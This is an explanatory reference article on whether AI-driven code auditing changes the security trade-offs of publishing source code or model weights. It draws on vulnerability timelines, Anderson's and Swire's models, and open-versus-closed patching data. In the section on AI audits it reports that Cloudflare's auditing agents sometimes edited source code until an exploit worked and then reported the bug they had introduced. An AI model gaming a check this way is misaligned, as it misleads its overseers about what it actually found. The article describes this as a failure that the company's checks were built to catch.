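# Does automated code auditing change the security case for publishing source code and model weights?

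## What gets published, and how is a security flaw found, fixed or exploited?

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that a trained person can read. For most programs that people install, a compiler turns this text into a binary, which computers can run but people find hard to read. A publisher can release the source code, the binary, both or neither. Source code shows how a program works and therefore where it may go wrong. People have argued for decades over whether publishing it helps those who repair software more than those who attack it. AI agents that read code and look for flaws have reopened this argument, and AI developers face a version of it when they decide whether to release a model.

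A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to breach its security, such as an error that lets strangers past a login page. Many bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities. An exploit is the program or input that an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability.

### Degrees of openness

The most closed software never leaves its owner's computers. Users of a hosted service such as Gmail receive web pages and responses from Google's servers, but Google keeps both the source and the binary of the program on those servers. Microsoft Windows and Adobe Acrobat Reader, which *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) lists as closed-source software, run on the customer's own machine, so the customer has the binary. The customer, or an attacker who gets a copy, can try to decompile the binary, which means reconstructing readable code from it.

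Some publishers let outsiders read their source code but restrict what they may do with it. Epic Games opens the source of its Unreal Engine to anyone who registers and accepts its terms, which limit whom they may share it with. An open-source licence, like those of Linux and the Apache web server, also lets anyone change the code and redistribute it. An attacker can read Unreal Engine about as easily as Linux. The open-source licence matters more for repair, because an outsider who finds a flaw in Linux may publish a corrected version without asking permission.

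AI models are also published to different degrees. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access only through an interface, where users send in text and get text back. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it opened in April 2026 to a limited group of companies and open-source developers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Meta's Llama models are open-weight, meaning that people can download them, run them on their own machines and train them further, but Meta did not publish the training data. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo's weights together with the training code and data, so that others could retrace how the model was made.

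### The life of a vulnerability

Security researchers use a standard list of dates for a vulnerability, from the day it enters the code to the day a user installs the fix. Outsiders seldom see all of them. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found no published date for when any of them was reported to the vendor. A flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs many servers, is an exception.

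The flaw entered FreeBSD's code in November 2008, in the part that checks who is asking a file server for files. The code copied an incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the message would fit. Most vulnerabilities start as careless mistakes like this one, although Schryen notes that a developer can also plant one on purpose. The flaw shipped in FreeBSD 8.0 and stayed in place for 17 years. Anyone who found it in that time and kept quiet could have attacked servers whose owners had no fix to install.

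Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found the flaw with the company's model Claude and reported it on 19 March 2026. FreeBSD acknowledged the report the same day, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*. Both sides kept the flaw secret until the fix came out. This agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. It is part of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and gives it a fixed time to prepare a patch before the details come out. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes this as the de facto practice today. Anthropic allows at most 90 days plus 45. Some finders still publish sooner. In November 2026 researchers disclosed five flaws in the web server nginx, each with a working exploit, before the company F5 had patched them, Otto (2026) reported in *It’s NGINX’s turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches*.

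FreeBSD took a week. The fix by markj (2026), dated 24 March, adds the missing check on message length in *rpcsec_gss*. Anyone reading its public description would learn that the flaw let an outsider run code on the server. FreeBSD (2026) added the fix to its public code early on 26 March and issued a security advisory about three hours later. Anthropic released its full report on 2 June. The last date in the list, when each administrator installed the update, is recorded only by the administrators, if at all.

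The process went less smoothly for Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Separate organisations package the shared Linux core into "distributions" for users, so after the core developers fix a flaw, each distribution still has to ship the update. The core developers committed their fix on 1 April 2026, and the flaw was publicly announced on 29 April. At that point some major distributions had still not shipped the update, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* reports that a working exploit was on the web within 24 hours. According to the timeline in Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May. Attacks may have begun earlier, since CISA lists a flaw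 only after it has been exploited.

| Stage | FreeBSD flaw | Copy Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the code | November 2008 | Present in most distributions released since 2017 |
| Finder reports it | 19 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 |
| Fix appears in public code | 26 March 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Public announcement | 26 March 2026 | 29 April 2026 |
| Users install the update | No public record | No public record |

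A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about. An n-day is publicly known, usually has a fix available, and remains on machines whose owners have not updated. By these definitions, the FreeBSD flaw stopped being a zero-day on 19 March and became an n-day on 26 March, and it was neither in the week between. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, uses "zero-day" more broadly for any flaw without a released patch, which would include the FreeBSD flaw during that week.

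An attacker can step in at nearly every stage. While the flaw is a zero-day, an attacker who finds it can exploit it before the developers know about it. During an embargo, someone else may find the same flaw, or the secret may leak. Open projects also have an inherent gap between a public fix and a finished update. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes how Firefox developers first put a patch into a public repository, then merged it into the release versions, and only after that sent users the update, so anyone watching the repository could see the change before users received it. Once the update is out, an attacker can compare the program before and after it, a technique called patch diffing, and attack people who are slow to install it. To protect those people, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. Carlini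 and colleagues hold, without giving a figure, that n-days account for a large fraction of real-world harm.

A patch is also code and can introduce a new vulnerability, which is why Schryen draws the life cycle of a vulnerability as a loop.

### How people found flaws before AI

The oldest way to find a flaw is to read the code. A specialist looks most closely at the places where the program receives data from untrusted sources and considers what would happen if that data were malformed. A good reviewer can find any kind of flaw this way, but the work is slow and good reviewers are scarce.

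Static analysis automates some of the reading with a conventional program, which examines code without running it and flags patterns that often cause errors, such as copying data into memory without checking its length. It scans a million lines quickly but raises many false alarms, because a check elsewhere in the code may make a dangerous-looking pattern harmless. A person then has to sort through the alarms.

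Fuzzing looks for flaws by running a program on many generated inputs, without reading its code. For FFmpeg, a widely used library that decodes video, researchers generate millions of random video files, feed them to the program and watch for crashes. Better fuzzers track which inputs reach parts of the program that no earlier input had reached, and generate variations on those. Fuzzing requires no knowledge of what the program is for and can run day and night. It works poorly when a flaw appears only under several unlikely conditions at once, or when the program immediately rejects nearly every random input, for example because it lacks a valid checksum. It also detects only visible failures, which in practice are mostly crashes.

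### An AI audit, step by step

In the first attempts to use language models for this work, the models only read the code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that its engineers had models of the GPT-4 generation review risky code, but the rate of false alarms made the method impractical at scale. The models have since improved, but Mozilla attributes much of the improvement in results to the software around them, which lets a model run the program and test its guesses.

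Carlini and colleagues place a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no connection to the Internet. A model then ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that takes in raw data from the Internet or handles logins gets a 5. The researchers start many copies of the model, beginning with the highest-ranked files, and give each copy a different file so that they don't report the same bug hundreds of times.

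Each copy reads the code and identifies a possible bug, for example that a message's stated length could exceed the space set aside for it. It runs the program and sends such a message to test this. If nothing breaks, it can add logging or use a debugger, then revise or drop the guess. Finally, it reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with the steps and input needed to reproduce the failure.

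A new agent receives that report and checks whether the bug is real and interesting. This step filters out real bugs that would affect only one user in a million. Finally, Anthropic pays professional human reviewers to check the most severe findings before it sends them to the maintainers, who would otherwise have to do the sorting themselves.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and protects web traffic, checks its agents' findings more strictly. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system in which the checking agent's only task is to disprove the finding, and it cannot file findings of its own. A different model later repeats the check. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code until their exploit worked and then reported the bug they had just created, so the company now accepts a finding only with a test that succeeds against the untouched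 code. The agent must also first state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses. A person reviews every fix before it goes in.

Mozilla allows one exception to the rule against modifying code. Firefox displays web pages inside a sandbox, a process with restricted permissions. A model looking for a way out of the sandbox may modify the code that runs inside it, because the test assumes that the attacker has already taken over that process.

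All of this works best for memory errors. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer manages memory by hand, and a mistake can make the program read or write outside the space it reserved, as the FreeBSD code did. A tool called AddressSanitizer adds checks that halt the program when this happens. A correct program should never do this, so nobody has to interpret the alarm. Carlini and colleagues treat the tool as a perfect test of whether a reported memory error exists, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit the error. Mozilla generally rates such failures as serious from the crash alone, because it assumes that someone with enough effort could turn any of them into an attack.

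A logic error gives no such signal. Suppose a website lets any customer open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the page's address. Nothing crashes, and every instruction runs as written. The code does something its owners didn't intend, but they may never have written down what they intended. To confirm the flaw, somebody has to know that invoices are private. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish intended behaviour from actual behaviour, for instance by recognising that a login function should admit only authorised users. They also concede that they have no near-perfect check for logic errors, and they give ease of verification as one reason for concentrating on memory errors. Tallies of confirmed AI findings will therefore over-represent flaws that a machine can confirm.

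### Kerckhoffs's rule and Raymond's claim

Arguments for publishing code usually draw on two older ideas. The second of Auguste Kerckhoffs's six principles for military ciphers, published in 1883, is that a cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Security then depends on the key, which users can change. Under this rule, designers must assume that the enemy knows the design, but they don't have to publish it. The other idea is about repair, and comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who based it on how volunteers built Linux. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), he wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His fuller version is that with enough testers and fellow developers, almost every problem will be found quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. Raymond had in mind all kinds of bugs, and readers who wanted the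 program to work. In response, Schryen cites Levy, who granted that the source was available but asked whether anyone was reading it.

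## In theory, does publishing code help attackers or defenders more?

Raymond and Levy focused on people who read published code to repair it, but attackers can read it too. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, published in 2002, the Cambridge University security engineer Ross Anderson showed that, under the standard assumptions about how testing improves software, making flaws easier for everyone to find makes no difference in the long run. He offers this result as a baseline, not as a verdict on real programs. He compares it to the theorem that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, when European governments sold mobile-phone spectrum, small differences in the auction rules led to huge differences in the proceeds. Such a theorem is useful because it directs attention to the ways real cases depart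 from the ideal.

### Why the advantage cancels

Take a single bug that a fraction r of random tests would trigger. The chance that it survives t tests is e^(−rt). As long as it survives, it adds r to the program's failure rate, which is the chance that the next test hits some remaining bug. If programmers repair every bug as soon as a test reveals it, the expected failure rate after t tests is the sum over all the original bugs:

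failure rate = sum of r × e^(−rt) ≈ K/t

An attacker's search is simply a further series of tests, so the same number measures how quickly an attacker will succeed. (Anderson's main text omits the leading r from the sum; his appendix includes it.)

For any one bug, r × e^(−rt) is largest at r = 1/t, where it is about 0.37/t. Much easier bugs have almost certainly been found by time t, and much harder ones rarely show up. A program that began with N bugs therefore can't have a failure rate above 0.37N/t, however its bugs vary in difficulty. Brady, Anderson and Ball argue in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that a large system's failure rate stays close to a limit of this form, K/t, over a wide range of t, with K depending on the initial quality of the code. This corresponds to bugs spread evenly across orders of magnitude of difficulty, with about as many taking between 1,000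 and 10,000 hours to find as between 10,000 and 100,000. The three found that spread in records of bugs in IBM software, at least among the harder bugs, but among the easier ones the number of bugs rose with difficulty.

Engineers know the result as the rule of thumb that a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

Without the source code, a vulnerability is harder to find by a factor of λ, the search penalty. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. Suppose λ is 5, K is 1, and defenders have tested an open program for 10,000 hours. An attacker who also has the source can expect to search for about 10,000 hours before finding a bug. If only the attacker loses the source, the expected search rises to about 50,000 hours, so secrecy helps the defenders.

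But suppose the defenders never had the source either. Their 10,000 hours of testing would then find only as many bugs as 2,000 hours with the source. After that testing, an attacker with the source would find a bug in about 2,000 hours, and one without it would need five times as long, or 10,000 hours again. Testing without the source leaves a failure rate of K/(t/λ), and the attacker's lack of source divides that by λ, giving K/t. The closed program contains more bugs than the open one, but each is harder to find, and the two effects cancel exactly.

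Anderson says this holds only if there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent of one another, testers find them at random, and programmers fix them immediately. λ must also be the same for attackers and defenders, and K must be the same whether or not the programmers expect strangers to read their code.

### When the vendor already has the source

For this report's question, the weak point is the idea that defenders of closed software work without its source, since vendors' own staff have it. Anderson knew this, but argued that tens of thousands of outside users trying a test release would soon do far more testing than the few dozen employees who tested it earlier, even if λ were 100. That was reasonable when people did the testing, but it is less safe when a vendor can run as many auditing agents on its own code as it is willing to pay for.

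The following extension is this reference's own, not Anderson's. Let the insiders always have the source. Count the defenders' testing in hours with source, so that an outsider's five hours without it count as one if λ is 5. Publication multiplies this effective testing by m, because outsiders now work more efficiently and new ones may join. It multiplies the hours that attackers put in by n, because some who would never have bothered with a binary will read source code. Each attacker's hour also becomes λ times as productive. Attackers' finds therefore change by a factor of λn/m, and

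open code is safer when m > λ × n

Anderson's theorem is the special case in which no defender had the source before publication. Publication then makes every defender λ times as effective, so m = λ, and with n = 1 the two sides of the condition are equal.

When insiders already have the source, publication makes only outside testers more efficient. Without new testers, m is therefore less than λ and the condition is not met. If attackers' hours stay the same, meeting it requires publication to attract new testing worth more than (λ − 1) times the hours that insiders already put in. The table illustrates this with invented figures. In every row, outside users do 100,000 hours of testing, and K and n are both 1.

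| Insiders' hours | New testers' hours if published | λ | Attacker's search if closed | Attacker's search if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 5 | 150,000 hours | 110,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 5 | 150,000 hours | 170,000 hours |
| 310,000 | 60,000 | 5 | 1,650,000 hours | 470,000 hours |
| 310,000 | 60,000 | 1.1 | 441,000 hours | 470,000 hours |

In the second row, publication brings in enough volunteer testers to make the open version safer. The third row adds 300,000 hours' worth of automated auditing that the vendor pays for. Both versions become much safer, but the same volunteers now add little to what the vendor has done, so m falls from 5.7 to 1.4 and the closed version is much safer than the open one. In the last row, λ drops to 1.1, as it might if AI agents could work from a binary almost as well as from source. Secrecy then gives very little protection, and the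 volunteers' testing is enough to make the open version safer again.

Cheap auditing thus has two opposing effects on the condition. It lowers m where the vendor pays for audits, and it may lower λ for any program whose binary an attacker can obtain. If both approach 1, publishing the code has little effect on security unless it changes the number of attackers, which is a real possibility. In the second row, a 20% rise in attackers' hours would be enough to make publication a mistake.

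Under this condition, a volunteer project with hardly any insider hours needs few newcomers to justify openness, but a large company that audits its code continuously would need a great many unless λ is close to 1.

### A million bugs

So far the bugs have varied widely in difficulty. Anderson had earlier worked an example in which they don't vary at all, and attackers do much better in it. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, supposes that a product the size of Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find. Somebody who doesn't care which bug turns up will find one in about 1,000 hours. His attacker, Paddy, has a day job and manages 1,000 hours a year. His defender, Brian, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours a year. After one year Paddy has a bug and Brian has 10,000, but the chance that Brian's haul includes Paddy's bug is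 only 1%. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from his own figures. The corrected numbers make his point stronger.)

Suppose that AI now makes both sides 1,000 times faster, so that each of a million bugs takes a million hours to find on average. An attacker who starts at once will find one in about an hour. If defenders search for a million hours first, each bug has a 1 − 1/e chance of being found, so they remove 63% of them. That leaves 368,000 bugs, and the attacker still needs only 2.7 hours to find one.

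To bring the attacker's work back up to the original 1,000 hours, defenders must reduce the total to 1,000 bugs. This takes a million hours times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 million hours, roughly what 790 copies of an agent could do in a year. Beyond that point, defenders are better off than they were originally, and every further 690,000 hours they spend doubles the attacker's work.

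So a tool that speeds up both sides equally can help attackers for a long time before it helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found this pattern in a more general model of cyberattacks: growth in investment favours attack when investment is low and defence when it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes the pattern to two properties: an attacker can use any vulnerability the defender has missed, and a fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. In the million-bug example, if both sides search for equally long, the number of bugs known only to the attacker peaks at 250,000, when each side has found half of all the bugs. It doesn't drop below one until each side has found all but about one of the million.

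How long the bad period lasts depends on how much bugs vary in difficulty. Suppose a program follows K/t, with K set to 1,000, and defenders had already spent a million hours on it before the new tools arrived. The attacker then initially needs 1,000 hours to find a bug, the same as with Anderson's identical bugs, and this falls to one hour when both sides speed up.

| Defenders' hours with the new tools | Attacker's search, identical bugs | Attacker's search, evenly spread bugs |
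|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 million | 2.7 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 6.9 million | 1,000 hours | 6,900 hours |
| 13.8 million | about 1,000,000 hours | 13,800 hours |

When some bugs are harder to find than others, defenders recover much sooner, because they quickly fix the easy bugs that an attacker would also have found first. But hard bugs always remain, and each doubling of the attacker's search takes twice as much work as the last.

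Evidence from fuzzing mostly supports the spread. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed over four CPU-years of campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice the machines found the same bugs in half the time, but each additional new bug required exponentially more machines. The K/t law implies this, because under it the number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of t. In their illustration, a defender whose 25,000 machines have stopped finding anything moves to 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs in a month and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most five more. Böhme and Falk rescaled the recorded times of ordinary runs rather than running fleets of this size, and they assumed that machines share progress without overhead. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that the gains from adding well-coordinated machines can be more than proportional, which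 would weaken the law.

Human searchers seem to run out of bugs more slowly than simple fuzzers do. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the rate of new discoveries over time as C × t^(−α), where C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly that rate falls. In Anderson's law, α is 1. Simple fuzzers had values between 2 and 4, and their discoveries dropped to almost nothing within months. People who reported bugs to a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for vulnerabilities, had a collective α of about 0.4, so they would still be finding new bugs after ten years.

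Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster search helps clear out flaws before release, whereas more creative search could be counterproductive because it keeps turning up vulnerabilities that defenders must manage and attackers can exploit. AI auditing probably makes search more creative as well as faster.

The exponent matters for publication too. If finds fall as t^(−α), open code is safer when m^α > λn. With λ at 5 and n at 1, publication would have to multiply effective testing by 56 at the bounty hunters' α of 0.4, but only by 2.2 at an α of 2. Anderson's exact cancellation holds only at an α of 1. Below that, extra testing reduces risk too little to offset the help that source code gives attackers. The value of 0.4 may be unreliable, since Lohn and Jackson assume a constant rate of attempts and participation in a bounty programme can change from week to week. They also wrote before AI agents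 did this work, so α for those agents can't be determined from their figures.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson devotes most of his paper to reasons real software might not behave as the theorem predicts. Several of them matter more once auditing takes little effort.

K/t describes a program after long testing by settled methods, so it doesn't hold just after a new method appears. Anderson gives the example of an academic who publishes a new type of attack. Anyone can read the Linux source to see whether the attack applies, but trying it on Windows requires building test cases and tools first, so attackers of the open system have a head start for a while. Brady and colleagues observed a similar effect with human testers. When one tester has worked on software until it seems reliable, a second tester often finds important bugs soon after receiving it. An AI agent is a second tester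 for nearly all existing code. During such a period secrecy can delay attackers, but not always by a useful amount. In the million-bug example, a λ of 5 would increase the attacker's 2.7 hours to less than 14.

Bugs are also less independent than the theorem requires. When Anderson wrote, many reported bugs were stack overflows, memory errors like the one in FreeBSD. This similarity first helped attackers, who could try the same kind of malformed input on one program after another. Later it helped defenders, because a change to a compiler could remove a whole class of such bugs. Brian wouldn't need to find Paddy's particular bug if one change removed half a million bugs.

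Correlation can also make a closed system fail suddenly. Banks protected the PINs of cash-machine customers with specialised processors, which had looked safe for some 20 years because few outsiders had examined their design. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Cheap auditing could make other obscure products fail as suddenly, if attackers can obtain the binaries.

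A different kind of correlation arises if attackers and defenders use the same AI models. They may then find the same bugs in much the same order, so a defender who starts first could fix most of the bugs the attacker would otherwise have found. This could reduce Paddy's advantage, which depended on the two men finding different bugs.

New code can account for most of a program's risk because it has had little testing. Suppose an old component with a K of 100 has had a million hours of testing, and programmers add a new one with a K of only 1 and test it for 1,000 hours. The old component contributes 0.0001 failures an hour and the new one 0.001, or ten-elevenths of the total. Anderson concludes that a program may reach a rough balance in which each round of new features cancels the gains from the last round of repairs. The 6.9 million hours in the million-bug example would provide lasting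 safety only for code that nobody changes. The safety of code that changes every week depends on whether defenders audit each change before attackers see it. A closed vendor can audit changes privately before shipping them, whereas an open project that develops in public shows each change to everyone at once. Anderson notes that source access also makes new code easier to pick out.

The theorem's most generous assumption is that programmers repair each bug as soon as testers find it. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Brady and colleagues show that the K/t law still holds, with little change, if programmers fix a constant share of the bugs testers find, say 85%. It fails if programmers can fix only a certain number each month, because further testing then lengthens the queue of repairs without lowering the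 failure rate. In that case, m in the condition above must count only the testing that ends in a repair.

Under the K/t law, an open program needs about K × ln λ more bug fixes than a closed one to reach the same failure rate. If K is 1,000 and λ is 5, that is about 1,600 extra fixes. Anderson mentions this extra work as a rational reason for a vendor to keep its source from outside testers.

A fix also has to be installed before it protects a system. Lohn and Jackson cite data showing that, for about half of all vulnerabilities, half of the affected systems had the patch within roughly 100 days. They conclude that installing patches faster could matter more than automating either patches or exploits. Eric Rescorla's argument also rests on the delay in installing patches. He argues that publishing fixes can do more harm than good if attackers were unlikely to find the same flaws anyway, which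 Anderson calls a disturbing argument.

Free-riding also limits m. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore describe three cases distinguished by the economist Hal Varian: security may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the best single effort, or on the worst. Testing depends mostly on total effort, while whether a vulnerability is introduced at all may depend on the most careless programmer. Where total effort counts, those who gain most relative to their costs do the work, and the others leave it to them. Total effort then falls short of what would be best for everyone, although it still rises as more people join.

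A library that thousands of companies use may therefore get far less auditing than its users could jointly afford. Cheaper audits make it easier for one company to act, but each still has a reason to leave the work to others. Attackers don't have this problem, because whoever finds a bug can use it. A closed-source vendor with paying customers also has a clearer reason to pay for audits, though Anderson has seen too many vendors fail to act on bug reports to rely on that. One vendor spent the whole notice period before publication arguing internally about which department was to blame.

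### Swire's model of disclosure

Anderson's λ covers the difficulty of finding a flaw but leaves out what attackers learn by trying and failing. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, began with that learning. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) asks when programmers are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when soldiers are right that "loose lips sink ships". Swire uses the example of a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but fails once trespassers can come back, learn where the pit is and tell their friends.

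Hidden traps work especially badly in software that people install. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. This would deter an attacker who had only one copy, but attackers can get as many copies as they like, try every way in at home and post the answer online. He finds that secrecy works better for surveillance, because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there.

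His 2004 article presents this as a two-by-two table, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. One axis is how much disclosure helps attackers, and the other is how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain | Military |

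A military can send improvements to known defenders through its command structure, so publication adds little for them. Disclosure is more valuable when a system has many independent users, there is no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to install a fix, as is true of most widely used software.

On Swire's reasoning, the case for publishing source code is weaker for a hosted service than for a program whose binary is already on millions of machines. Attackers can probe Gmail repeatedly, but every probe passes through Google's servers, where Google can record it, block the sender and change the program for all users at once. What attackers learn from one probe may therefore help them less in the next.

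Automated auditing changes where some software belongs in the table. If an agent can find a flaw in a binary without help, attackers learn little more from the published source, and the program moves to the left. If the vendor's agents have already found the flaws outsiders would report, publishing helps defenders less, and the program moves down. A program that makes both moves could end up in the public-domain corner, where disclosure makes little difference to attackers or defenders.

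*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack, 2004) points out that Swire ranks the effects only as high or low. Shostack also doubted Swire's analogy with efficient capital markets, which implies that attackers would often know about a vulnerability before anyone disclosed it. An underground market has higher transaction costs than a public one, and outsiders can't easily tell how well it works. In a reply to the post, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Swire's table is good for sorting cases, but a publisher whose program falls near the middle won't get an answer from it.

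Publishers also have competitive reasons to open or close their code, so their choice doesn't reveal what they believe about security. In a later article, outlined in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. A company may close its code to protect trade secrets, or open it to win developers over to its standard, whatever the effect on attackers.

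The theory leaves several quantities to be measured: λ, m, n, the spread of difficulty and the speed of repair. Comparing Linux with Windows can't isolate them, because the two also differ in their programmers, users and attackers. Anderson proposed, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and again in the later paper, studying code that had split into an open version and a closed one. Both versions would begin with the same bugs, so a difference in how quickly they became reliable would be easier to attribute to what happened after the split.

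## What did the record of open and closed software show before AI auditing?

Researchers had collected a good deal of data on real programs before AI agents could audit code, but almost none of it isolates the quantities in the theory. Schryen made one of the fullest direct comparisons of open and closed software in 2011.

### Seventeen packages

He grouped eight open and nine closed packages by function, so that browsers, for example, were compared with other browsers. He took their published vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database as of 31 January 2009 and checked by hand which versions each flaw affected. He then searched vendors' sites and public advisories for patches released up to 28 February. To measure how often flaws were published, he divided the days since a package's release by the number of flaws published in that time. The severity column below gives the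 median score on a scale from 0 to 10, and the last column gives the share of flaws for which he found no patch.

| Type | Package | Source | Days between disclosures | Median severity | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox 2 | Open | 5.2 | 6.4 | 20% |
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 13.3 | 6.8 | 66% |
| Email | Thunderbird 1 | Open | 13.8 | 6.8 | 5% |
| Email | Outlook Express 6 | Closed | 120.7 | 5.1 | 65% |
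| Web server | Apache 2 | Open | 40.6 | 5.0 | 26% |
| Web server | IIS 5 | Closed | 40.9 | 5.0 | 48% |
| Office | OpenOffice 2 | Open | 63.2 | 7.6 | 21% |
| Office | Microsoft Office 2003 | Closed | 19.2 | 9.3 | 4% |
| Operating system | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 | Open | 5.5 | 4.9 | 15% |
| Operating system | Debian 3.1 | Open | 6.5 | 4.9 | 14% |
| Operating system | Windows 2000 | Closed | 9.4 | 7.2 | 30% |
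| Operating system | Windows XP | Closed | 9.0 | 7.2 | 31% |
| Operating system | Mac OS X 10.2 | Closed | 4.6 | 6.8 | 7% |
| Database | MySQL 5 | Open | 46.0 | 4.9 | 24% |
| Database | PostgreSQL 8 | Open | 59.0 | 6.8 | 12% |
| Database | Oracle 10g | Closed | 29.8 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Database | DB2 v8 | Closed | 136.4 | 7.2 | Not listed |

A new Firefox flaw came out about every five days and a new Internet Explorer flaw every 13. In office software, flaws appeared more often in the closed package, and the two web servers had nearly the same rate. An earlier paper, *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009), concluded that the intervals between flaws were shorter for open source in half the cases and no different in the rest. In the 2011 article, Schryen warned against using these intervals to rank packages, because large or popular programs attract more bug hunters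 and he could find reliable figures on size and market share for only a few of the 17 packages.

Flaws in the closed packages, by contrast, tended to be more severe. The typical closed package had a median severity score of 6.8, against 5.7 for the typical open one, and about 46% of its flaws fell in the most severe band, against 30%. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06), but with only 17 packages, the tests could detect only a large difference. The result is therefore compatible with Anderson's prediction of equivalence but gives it little support.

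The patching figures vary most. In the median open package, 17.6% of flaws had no patch, compared with 30.4% in the median closed one. But Microsoft made six of the nine closed packages, and its unpatched share ranged from 4% in Office to about two-thirds in its browser and email program. Microsoft seems to have let the milder flaws wait, since the unpatched flaws in Internet Explorer had a median severity of 5.0 and the patched ones 9.3. Apple, also a closed vendor, left a smaller share unpatched than seven of the eight open projects did. Schryen concluded that each vendor's policy determined its patching, and that the style of development was not the main driver of security. The one advantage he saw in open source was that no open project patched as badly as the worst closed products.

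More recent repair times also vary widely between vendors. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, reported 376 flaws to vendors between 2019 and 2021 and gave each vendor 90 days to ship a fix, according to Schoen (2022). Fudzilla reported that Linux developers took 25 days on average and Microsoft took 83. Slashdot's *Linux Developers Patch Bugs Faster Than Microsoft, Apple, and Google, Study Shows* gives 44 days for Google, 46 for Mozilla and 69 for Apple.

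This looks good for open source, but Desde Linux's *Linux vulnerabilities are the fastest to fix* relays the team's warnings that the samples are small and that individual researchers choose what to attack. A Linux fix also has to pass through the distributions, as the Copy Fail case showed, so a fix made in 25 days may take longer to reach users.

### How long flaws survive

A program that nobody examines will have few published flaws, so some researchers have instead measured how long each known flaw was in the code before somebody fixed it. This measure depends less on how many people were looking. Because it requires the program's full history, nearly all of this work covers only open projects.

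In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and followed the code through 7.5 years and 14 later versions. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in version 2.3. Finding half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years, even though the developers were unusually committed to auditing.

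The supply did shrink, though, with people reporting 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of how the rate of discovery declines. Only a logarithmic model passed their tests, and in it the rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, as in Anderson's K/t law. But Schryen found a steady rate of disclosure in 12 of his 17 packages. A shrinking supply of flaws could go unnoticed if more people were searching, and finds could slow without any shrinkage if fewer were. Ozment and Schechter admit that they had no measure of search effort to distinguish these cases.

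Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities. They judge that both programs became more secure with age, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Firefox's flaws lasted for less time than OpenBSD's, perhaps because Firefox has far more developers and releases test versions to the public. Firefox also had nearly ten times as many flaws per line of code, a difference that openness can't explain because both projects are open source.

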